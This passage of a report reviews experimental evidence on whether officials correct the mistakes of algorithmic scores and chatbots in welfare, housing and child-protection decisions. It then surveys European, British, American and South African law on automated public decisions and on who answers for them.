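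| Participants | Dismissed the lowest scorer, algorithm's score | Dismissed the lowest scorer, consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants sided with the written assessment. The public treated the two kinds of score alike, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants. This doesn't look like automation bias, but it doesn't show good judgement either, because the researchers had told everyone that the score was 95 per cent accurate at predicting performance. If it was, dismissing the lowest scorer may often have been the better choice.

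The design also made disagreement easy, because participants saw a colleague's opinion next to the score. Housing officers often have no such evidence to compare. In the invented town, household D's file contained no doctor's letter to contradict its 21 points. Participants also made only one decision, using an unfamiliar tool. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that people may defer more after long experience with a reliable tool, as pilots do.

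The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence among participants of Dutch descent. For some, the lowest scorer had a common Moroccan-Dutch surname, El Amrani. Members of the public dismissed her in 12.3 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had a typical Dutch name. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, against 0.083 on the usual two-sided test). Most of the difference came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Their dismissal rate rose from 6.2 to 12.9 per cent, compared with a rise from 10.6 to 11.6 per cent among those given an algorithm's score. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that people use algorithms in particular to act on prejudice.

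The civil servants showed the reverse pattern, dismissing the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often (5.0 against 8.3 per cent). They were surveyed a few weeks after the Dutch cabinet had resigned over the childcare benefits affair, and a third of them mentioned the affair when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the affair had made them more alert to discrimination. They concede that the civil servants may instead have given the answers they thought respectable, especially since the survey panel had links to the government. Because the survey was anonymous, it can't show which explanation is correct.

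Real decisions in American courts provide stronger evidence of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study of Kentucky, which made risk scores mandatory in pretrial decisions in 2011. Judges there were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. The judges may have known things about the defendants that the score left out, but the pattern is worrying for any office that relies on officers to correct a biased ranking.

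### Advice that fits an officer's judgement

Officers can also prefer advice that agrees with their professional experience. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked 124 Dutch police officers where they would wait for fleeing suspects in up to three scenarios, and collected 294 responses. A mock AI system recommended one of two locations. The researchers varied whether the recommendation matched what officers generally consider sensible and whether the system gave a reason for it. For example, officers expect robbers to escape by motorway after a cash machine robbery, so the location near the motorway was the matching one.

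Officers rated their trust in advice that matched their own judgement 0.38 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, than their trust in advice that went against it. Even the conflicting advice scored between 4.7 and 5.0 on average, above the midpoint of 4. Selten and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

The effect on behaviour may also be small. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds of following the advice, so 0.38 points would correspond to about 10 per cent. This is only a correlation, because the researchers randomised the advice but not the officers' trust.

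Giving a reason had no statistically significant effect on trust, but the estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a gain of 0.4 points, as large as the effect of matching advice. Each reason was a single sentence, such as that robbers often flee by motorway, which an officer could accept or doubt but not check. Amsterdam's Smart Check instead pointed officers to particular facts in a file, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether that kind of explanation would help them find a mistake. Neither location counted as wrong, so the experiment also can't show whether experience leads officers to the right answer or only to a familiar one.

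### Fair and discriminatory advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human overseers prevent discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

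One group decided without advice. Another had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and a third had advice from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers warned people with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also showed how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade.

The professionals followed both models to the same small extent. Even when a model's overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

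The generic model still changed who got chosen. People who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. Discrimination by nationality persisted even with the fair model. An officer who ignores most of a model's advice can therefore still pass on its bias, because the advice is skewed in the same direction every time.

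EU Policy Lab (2025) suggests in its summary of the experiment that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. That is fair if it means that overseers let a model's bias through. But the experiment did not find that AI strengthened people's own prejudices, since their stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one.

The participants were given the same facts as the generic model and nothing else, so when they disagreed with it they were relying only on their own opinions. In housing allocation, a caseworker who has met the applicant may know something that isn't in the model's data.

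The follow-up interviews with 13 participants are more relevant to work in a welfare office. The participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. Housing officers also seldom learn what happened to the families they passed over, so they have little chance to find out when the ranking was wrong.

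### Child welfare screeners and a faulty score

Allegheny County, which now ranks homeless people with a predictive model, introduced a similar tool for its child maltreatment hotline in August 2016. Call workers decide whether to send someone to investigate a report. The tool shows them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will later go into care or that someone will report the family again. If the score for going into care is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

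A technical fault fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's history, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and analysed 11,802 reports in which workers had a real choice.

The workers used the tool, and of the reports that the correct calculation would have labelled mandatory, they investigated 58 per cent before the launch and 71 per cent afterwards. But they often departed from wrong scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports whose true score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15 per cent in the second, so the workers' extra concern was often justified.

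Workers were less good at resisting false alarms. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake, compared with 45 per cent of reports overall. Some of the mislabelled families may have deserved a visit anyway, since a true score of 17 is also high. Below the top scores, however, workers investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports with correct ones.

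The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the tool. Someone who hears an alarming call and reads a long case history will probably send an investigator whatever the score is. That protects the child just as well, but it doesn't lead anyone to repair the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, although workers might then have trusted the display and stopped reading the original records.

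These were trained officials making decisions about real children, so the study is more relevant to a benefit office than any of the survey experiments. But it covers only scores that differed from what the model should have calculated. A correctly calculated score did not count as wrong, even if the model had misjudged the family. The result gives some hope that an officer would notice a mistyped date in a file like household E's if she also had the tenancy agreement, but it provides no evidence that she would notice a badly chosen weight.

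### What helped the screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success but could not test them separately. The workers heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers hired later may lack that practice. Departing from the advice was also only moderately difficult. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" report, but they closed about a third of them.

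How officers respond to advice may also depend on the kind of question it answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, such as whether a machine has a fault. Most research on algorithm aversion concerns predictions of what people will do. An officer may therefore trust software too much when it indicates that an applicant fails a residence rule, and too little when it predicts that the applicant will become homeless.

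An officer's fears probably also affect which errors she corrects. In a Maryland study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges received sentencing recommendations that contained human mistakes. They discounted recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Hotline workers have a strong reason to avoid missing a child in danger, which fits the finding that they were better at correcting scores that were too low. An officer checking benefit claims may worry more about missing a fraud than about making an honest claimant find old bank statements. She might then be good at spotting a risky claim that the model missed, but slow to clear a claimant it wrongly flagged.

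Like the hotline workers, Allegheny's housing intake workers talk to clients and can use a questionnaire if the score looks wrong. The coordinator who fills a vacancy from the top of the list has much less information to check the score against, so the hotline result is a poor guide to her decisions.

### Caseworkers who get answers from a chatbot

More recent experiments concern language models. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people claim benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food stamps, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a doctor. Of these, 31 worked without help, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each question. The researchers set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53 to 100 per cent.

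The caseworkers without chatbot help answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher among those with the most accurate chatbots, which were right at least 96 per cent of the time, and 8 points higher among those with the least accurate. But a wrong suggestion greatly reduced accuracy on the question it concerned. The first three columns of figures below come from the 35 questions on which the chatbot was wrong for at least some participants.

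| Questions | Correct without help | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

The last column follows from the others. If *U* is the caseworkers' accuracy without help, *R* their accuracy after a right suggestion and *W* their accuracy after a wrong one, a chatbot improves their work only if it is right more often than

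(*U* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*).

This assumes that a suggestion has the same effect whatever the chatbot's overall accuracy, which is plausible because caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. A mediocre chatbot can therefore help a lot with hard questions and still do harm on easy ones. Nava's chatbot, which inspired the study, got 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 76 per cent of a smaller set when it answered freely. The easy row covers just four questions, so its break-even point is a rough estimate.

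This is the clearest evidence of automation bias in any of these experiments, because many caseworkers would have answered correctly without the chatbot. They also rejected good advice, getting only 65 per cent of the hard questions correct even when the chatbot was always right. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04).

Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, which made the test harder than office work in one respect. At work, a caseworker could check the policy manual if she had time and suspected a mistake. These caseworkers also advise applicants rather than decide claims, which limits the comparison with benefit officers. Their errors can still do harm, because a person who is wrongly told he doesn't qualify may never apply.

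Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots should quote the relevant policy word for word so that caseworkers can verify an answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) offers some support for this. Its assistant gave citations to people reviewing requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who has not answered a lawsuit. Reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with the assistant and worked 24 to 34 per cent faster. But the study compared using the assistant with having none, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the citations.

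Good results in a trial may not last when officials use a tool in their daily work. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that benefits caseworkers in a 14-week Los Angeles pilot tended to use an assistive chatbot less as time went on.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with eight officers who decide unemployment benefit claims in Colorado. The officers worked on 200 old claims, in some weeks with a tool that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers, and in other weeks without it. Quality reviewers then compared the questions without knowing who or what had written them. All eight officers called the tool useful, but it saved them only four seconds per claim on average and did not significantly improve their questions.

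The trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether these officers would catch a mistake. Reviewers preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to those the agency had originally sent, by 56 per cent to 26. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, had no backlog to clear, or taken more care because they were in a trial. If either of the last two explanations is right, the other experiments probably overstate how carefully officers check advice on an ordinary working day.

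### Answering for the result or for the method

Accountability might reduce automation bias if people work more carefully when they expect someone to examine their work. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on cockpits that found this effect, and consider it important for judges and other decision-makers in public view. Housing officers work with much less publicity, so the finding may not apply to them.

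What an officer has to answer for probably also matters. A manager can judge whether her decision turned out well (outcome accountability) or how she reached it (process accountability). Housing offices get so little feedback that outcomes are a poor guide, so a manager may instead judge her by her overrides, which stand out in the file. If she has to justify every departure from the ranking but never has to justify following it, she has a good reason to follow it even when she has doubts.

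Process accountability could avoid this if managers also asked officers what they had checked before accepting a score. This would take time, and officers could get into the habit of writing standard reasons. Scrutiny can also discourage people from following good advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) treats workers' concern for their image as an obstacle to using AI, and an officer who fears looking lazy might reject a correct score to show that she thinks for herself. An office could test which kind of accountability works better by randomly assigning its officers to one or the other and comparing how they handle the same set of past cases, some of them with wrong scores.

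### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring a human to oversee an algorithm can make matters worse. In his view, people do not reliably protect the public from an algorithm's mistakes, so the rule makes a flawed system look safe. The system then attracts less scrutiny while its harms continue, and agencies can adopt it and avoid accountability for the results. When an agency replies to a complaint that a person made the final decision, the officer who signed risks becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

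The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports Green's starting point, because trained professionals let a discriminatory model change their choices even after a warning. The finding that caseworkers gave up correct answers to easy questions also supports it. The hotline study is the best evidence against it. If the county had automated the decision, the families whose scores were too low might have had no visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that agencies should let people contradict the machine and design systems that help them find its mistakes.

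A narrower version of Green's argument can survive this objection. The hotline workers had independent information, experience and time, but an oversight rule that only requires a human decision does not guarantee any of these. The Australian delegate who confirms an algorithm's result formally satisfies such a rule, even though she can't change the funding level.

One can also reply, in line with Johnson and Zhang's argument about points tables, that an algorithm should be judged against the method it replaced. After Allegheny introduced its hotline tool, the share of investigated families whom investigators accepted for services rose from 18 to 21 per cent. The improvement is modest and other changes may have contributed, but it suggests that an imperfect tool with imperfect overseers can still be better than the earlier method. An agency is still not justified in using the officer's signature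 to deflect questions about the tool.

Other researchers want to improve human oversight. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) consider it as a means to fairness under European AI law. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations give overseers clear guidance, monitor their overrides for bias and stop relying on individuals alone. These recommendations are consistent with much of Green's criticism, since they give most of the work to the organisation.

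Green is right that an agency shouldn't get credit for a safeguard it has never tested. A housing or benefit office could test one fairly cheaply by giving its officers closed cases, some with deliberately wrong scores, and comparing how often they reject the wrong scores and the right ones. If the two rates are about the same, the officers are not correcting the system, and the agency should not cite their involvement as a reason to trust it.

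## What the law asks of the officer and the agency

European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, so an officer's involvement can determine whether an agency's use of a ranking is lawful. This gives the agency a strong interest in showing that a person made the decision, although experiments give little reason to assume that officers will correct a machine's mistakes. American courts start from the applicant's constitutional right to notice and a hearing. Under both approaches, the agency is usually the one that answers in court for a wrong result, and the officer's own conduct is a matter for her employer or profession.

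### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar extent. In practice this bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A welfare office will normally need such a law, because someone who depends on a benefit is hardly free to refuse consent.

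*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, makes it much harder for an agency to use the word "solely" to get around the ban. The agency could no longer so easily have software calculate a score and an officer sign the letter, and then argue that the officer had decided. In that case, a lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions.

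The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A narrower reading would also have left the woman without an explanation. SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have had no duty to do so because it had not decided anything, and the bank that made the decision did not know how the score worked. A housing officer who sees a score without its inputs is in much the same position as that bank.

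Banks followed the scores so consistently that the court did not have to decide how much influence is too much. That question soon arose for Austria's public employment service, the AMS, which had developed a model to predict jobseekers' prospects and sort them into high, medium and low groups. The model used ten kinds of facts, including age, gender, nationality group, education, health and care responsibilities. The middle group would have received the most funding. People in the low group would have kept access to 90–95 per cent of support measures but lost the expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

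An adviser was to make the final classification after an interview. The AMS planned to make the tool compulsory from January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. The authority feared that shorter interviews would lead advisers to routinely accept the computer's result. A federal court lifted the ban that December because the advisers had the last word and the AMS had given them guidelines and training.

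Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, annulled that judgment two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling (*Ro 2021/04/0010-11*, 2023). It held that the matter is not settled by the fact that an adviser makes the final decision, since the banks in the SCHUFA case did too. Guidelines and training might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still determine a jobseeker's group. The lower court had to find out which other factors advisers would consider and how much weight they would give them.

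The statute governing the AMS described its tasks clearly enough to let it process jobseekers' data, but did not authorise automated decisions. If the score was decisive, the tool would probably have been unlawful however accurate it was. In January 2026, the Austrian data protection authority repeated that legislators must regulate the permitted cases specifically, especially where an AI system is to make decisions about individuals (Datenschutzbehörde, 2026).

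On 1 September 2025 the federal court ruled for the AMS again. PPC Land reports that the court considered advisers "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score when their own assessment differed. Several arrangements supported this:

- The software showed advisers why it had placed someone in a group, and could not overwrite their corrections.
- A designated colleague in each regional office could check a doubtful result.
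- Managers monitored corrections so that they could step in if advisers accepted every score.
- Training told advisers to consider motivation, debts, housing and detailed qualifications, which the model left out.

These are good arrangements, and few of the housing offices described earlier have all of them. But the AMS never introduced the tool nationwide. It had to delete everything connected with the project in autumn 2020, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*. The court could therefore judge only a pilot, a set of instructions and some safeguards, not what busy advisers do after two years with a compulsory score. It found no indications that advisers would treat the score as decisive, but this is weak evidence because hardly anyone had used the tool under ordinary conditions.

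The ruling may also not be final, since Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) noted that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal. An appeal would make little difference to jobseekers, because the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said that the service would not revive the tool. He put the loss from its deletion at about €2.5 million.

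The European test concerns how much the score influences the outcome, not whether officers improve on it. An office could therefore pass even if its staff often override a good score for bad reasons. An officer who reads every file closely and agrees with an accurate score 98 times out of 100 might seem to be rubber-stamping it. To defend her work, the agency would need to show what she examined and what she could have changed.

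In French social housing, the score is decisive in some cases and not in others. Many committees in the south-east consult it only after ranking the candidates, so it can't be decisive there. But when the Paris region's housing directorate nominates the three highest scorers for a home reserved for state employees, whoever comes fourth loses the chance because of the score. The GDPR's definition of profiling is broad enough to cover a computerised points table. French law provides for the scoring, so the nomination may still be lawful if the safeguards are adequate.

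Losing a benefit certainly affects someone enough to fall under Article 22, but it is less clear whether being selected for a check does. It might if she has to spend two weeks collecting bank statements, particularly if her payments stop in the meantime, but it probably does not if an officer only looks at her file for five minutes.

Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on this took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. That is close to the SCHUFA question, but the consequences differ. British organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they tell the person and let her make representations, reach a human and contest the result.

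The ban now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A council that awards points for medical conditions must therefore still be careful about leaving the ranking to software, while a welfare office has more room to automate a decision that depends only on income and savings. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. These could give agencies certainty, but a minister could also use them to approve a very cursory review.

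The Department for Work and Pensions' model for benefit advances would probably pass the British test for payments, because an officer decides each referred request without seeing the score. But if a referral alone does not count as a significant decision, the Act's safeguards don't protect an honest claimant from a needless check.

### What the agency must arrange

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties that apply whether the score or the officer decides. Its strictest rules short of a ban apply to a list of high-risk uses. Annex III, point 5(a), covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim such help.

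Housing allocation appears to fall within this category when it involves AI. The Act's preamble lists housing assistance among the benefits and services on which vulnerable people depend. Because the ranking determines who is granted a home, an authority would have a weak argument that its software falls outside the category merely because staff have already established applicants' eligibility, though no leading judgment has yet settled the point. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile people, as a model does when it scores applicants on their personal circumstances.

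The more important limit is the Act's definition of AI, which excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The points tables in Lyon, Nice and Marseille would therefore fall outside the Act. A predictive model such as Allegheny's would be covered if a European city used it to allocate homes. A French authority can thus take 100 points from a family for turning down a flat without triggering any of the high-risk duties, although the penalty may affect the family more than many statistical models would.

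The landlord's legal status matters too. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on software for rationing humanitarian aid, notes that a charity's tool for its own caseload is clearly covered only when the charity acts on behalf of a public authority. A housing association could similarly argue that the law does not cover AI it uses to let its own homes, but the argument would be weaker for homes for which a council nominates the tenants.

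Models that select benefit claims for checks are another borderline case. Agencies use them to find payments to reduce or recover, but the models do not evaluate eligibility or reclaim money. Treating them as high-risk would fit the purpose of the category, since the Dutch childcare affair was one of Europe's best-known examples of harm from such a system.

An applicant who is refused a home can't yet rely on most of this. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Systems that public authorities already use before the rules start don't have to comply until August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before then.

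Once the duties apply, they fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A city that builds its own model, as Amsterdam did, is both provider and deployer.

For human oversight, the provider must design the system so that an overseer can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is a much better rule than one that only requires a signature, and it would rule out an arrangement like Australia's. But the European Commission's own experiment suggests that making overseers aware of a model's faults may achieve little.

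A deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, make sure the data it supplies are relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must tell people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. The data duty is relevant to mistakes like the mistyped year in household E's file, but mainly as a reason to check how staff enter dates, because a single wrong entry would not prove a breach.

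Before first using the system, a public body must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how human oversight will work, and what the body will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The body then notifies the regulator. The most useful part for a housing office may be having to write down in advance what an officer can do about a score she doubts. But the Act does not require the body to prove that its officers catch errors, which was Green's main criticism of oversight rules.

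The Act also gives anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is more useful to a benefit claimant who receives a refusal letter than to a family on a housing list, which may never get one. Unless a court treated each time a family was passed over as a decision, the right would miss most of the people whom a ranking disadvantages.

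The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions under Article 22 to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another credit-scoring case, the EU court held that the organisation must explain clearly which personal data it used and how, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If the organisation claims a trade secret, it must show the protected material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A housing office that buys a scoring tool should therefore make sure, before any applicant asks, that it can get this information from the vendor.

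### What the applicant is owed

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. The most relevant case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), predates these systems. New York residents challenged the practice of ending welfare payments before giving recipients a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this violated the constitutional guarantee of due process, because a poor person could be left with nothing to live on while waiting to prove the officials wrong.

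Before stopping the payments, the agency had to give notice with detailed reasons and let the recipient appear in person, present evidence, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial person who had not taken part in the original decision then had to decide the case and state the reasons and evidence relied on. An official who reported only that a computer had produced a lower number would be unlikely to meet this requirement.

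The Court soon narrowed the rule in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which let the government stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It told courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. Due process also protects what a person is entitled to, so a family on a waiting list for vouchers that the agency may distribute as it likes has a much weaker claim than a family whose voucher the agency takes away.

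In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities relied on this right to challenge the formula the state used to set their yearly care budgets. Many had found their budgets cut without being told why. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. When the recipients' experts examined it, they learned that its makers had thrown out about two thirds of the records they had collected because of errors and gaps.

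In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that the budget tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process and that the state had to fix it. The judge also required better notices and a fairer way to challenge a budget. The ruling went beyond *Goldberg*, which concerned how an agency treats an individual case. Even a perfect hearing would not have helped much if the hearing officer had applied the same bad formula again, a weakness the Australian reviews share.

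Arkansas recipients won on a different ground. The state's nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her weekly help cut from 56 hours to 32. The court proceedings revealed that a software vendor had used a version that didn't properly account for diabetes, and that cerebral palsy was also miscoded.

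In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm, and a trial judge permanently barred its use the next year. The legal fault was that the department adopted the new rule without first properly telling the public what would change. The judges did not need to decide how many hours of care anyone should have had, which makes this kind of claim easier to win. The fault is also easier for a state to fix, since it can publish the same algorithm, invite comments and adopt it again.

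South African courts have considered a benefit system in which officers played almost no part. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays R370 a month to people with little or no income. Rules from April 2022 made applications online-only and often treated the result of automated checks as final, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The checks used bank accounts and government databases. Any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant had received on someone else's behalf.

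The automated procedure didn't require anyone to ask about such a deposit, though an officer could do so in a minute. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The checks can't explain the whole drop, because the government had also set a very low income limit.

In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria found the online-only procedure, the bank verification and the flawed database checks unlawful. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) describes in detail his conclusion that officials had stayed within budget by "using procedural barriers" to keep out people who qualified. If he is right, better software alone would not have solved the problem, because the checks excluded eligible people to save money. He also ordered the government to accept applications in person, which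 would let applicants deal with an officer face to face again.

The appeals procedure did not make up for the missing officer. Appeals that repeat the original checks will mostly repeat their errors. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the two groups that brought the case cite a 33 per cent database error rate, measured by wrongful exclusions, and say that 99 per cent of appeals fail. These are one side's figures, and a high failure rate could also mean that most appellants do have too much income to qualify. But if even a third of them had been wrongly excluded, far more than 1 per cent of appeals would succeed under a working procedure.

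Applicants now appeal to an independent tribunal, which examines agency records, bank checks and income databases, as Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?* explains. They must file a separate appeal for each month, and an answer can take 60 to 90 days. A man wrongly rejected by the computer in January may have to appeal again for February and March before he learns the result of his first appeal. If the tribunal rejects his appeal, he has 180 days to ask the High Court to review the decision, but that is not a realistic remedy for most people disputing R370.

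The government appealed Twala's ruling, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the judges asked whether an online system unfairly excludes people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and whether the existing kiosks and other help were enough. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year.

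That figure covers much more than the checks. Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people the government estimates are in the target group would cost about R81 billion a year, so the Treasury must also be counting a larger grant or a higher income limit, both of which Twala ordered over time. The court could uphold his findings on verification and still disagree with him about the budget. It had not ruled by late November, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

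### Who bears the consequences

In all these cases the government or one of its agencies had to defend the system. The GDPR deliberately makes the controller, the organisation that determines why and how it uses personal data, responsible for complying and for proving it. An officer who uses her employer's system as instructed is not the controller. The Dutch tax administration paid the fine for its use of nationality, and no individual official had to contribute.

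A fine may not deter a public body, since taxpayers fund it. The GDPR and the AI Act both let EU countries decide whether and how far regulators can fine public authorities. An order to stop using a system, like the Austrian ban, or to decide a case again often helps applicants more than a fine.

Although *K.W. v. Armstrong* names Richard Armstrong, who headed Idaho's health department, the plaintiffs sued him as the holder of that office, and the judge's order bound whoever held it next. Plaintiffs sue officeholders this way because US states are largely immune from direct suits in federal court. People can also sue officials personally for damages when they violate constitutional rights, but qualified immunity protects officials unless they broke a clearly established rule. A caseworker who followed a flawed formula on her department's orders would seldom lose such a case, but an official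 who cut off a family's welfare without any notice, decades after *Goldberg*, would be much easier to sue.

An officer's legal authority is separate from her personal liability. In Britain, under the rule from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a civil servant can exercise a minister's power without a personal delegation, and the law treats the decision as the minister's. Councils delegate their powers to officers more formally. In either case, a claimant challenges the public body's decision, even if an officer's name is on the decision letter.

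Authority matters most when someone without it makes a decision. The contractor TP's agents can gather evidence when they review Universal Credit claims, but the department maintains that its own staff make the decisions. If a civil servant approved hundreds of the contractor's recommendations a day without opening the files, a claimant could argue that nobody with the power to decide had made the decision. A claimant could make the same argument if an officer adopted a computer's result without reading it. If the argument succeeded, the claimant would usually get a new decision, not compensation from the officer.

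The law holds individual officers accountable through discipline. A South African case that involved no algorithm shows how this differs from holding the agency accountable. Social development officials had imposed adoption requirements that were not in the law, and the Supreme Court of Appeal rejected their department's defence of its guidelines. The court also left in place an order referring the social workers' conduct to their professional council, according to UA.News' *South Africa’s appeals court finds adoption barriers unlawful*. One social worker had recommended placing a child with its grandparents without meeting the child or the prospective adoptive parents.

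The department had to answer for the guidelines because it had written them, and the social worker had to answer for making a recommendation without looking into the case. A housing office could divide responsibility the same way. It could fairly discipline an officer for ignoring a doctor's letter on the file or inventing a reason for an override, but not for the points table's omission of domestic violence. An officer who favours a friend or knowingly breaks the rules may also face a claim for misfeasance in public office, which English law allows against an official who deliberately abuses her power or doesn't care whether she is acting unlawfully.

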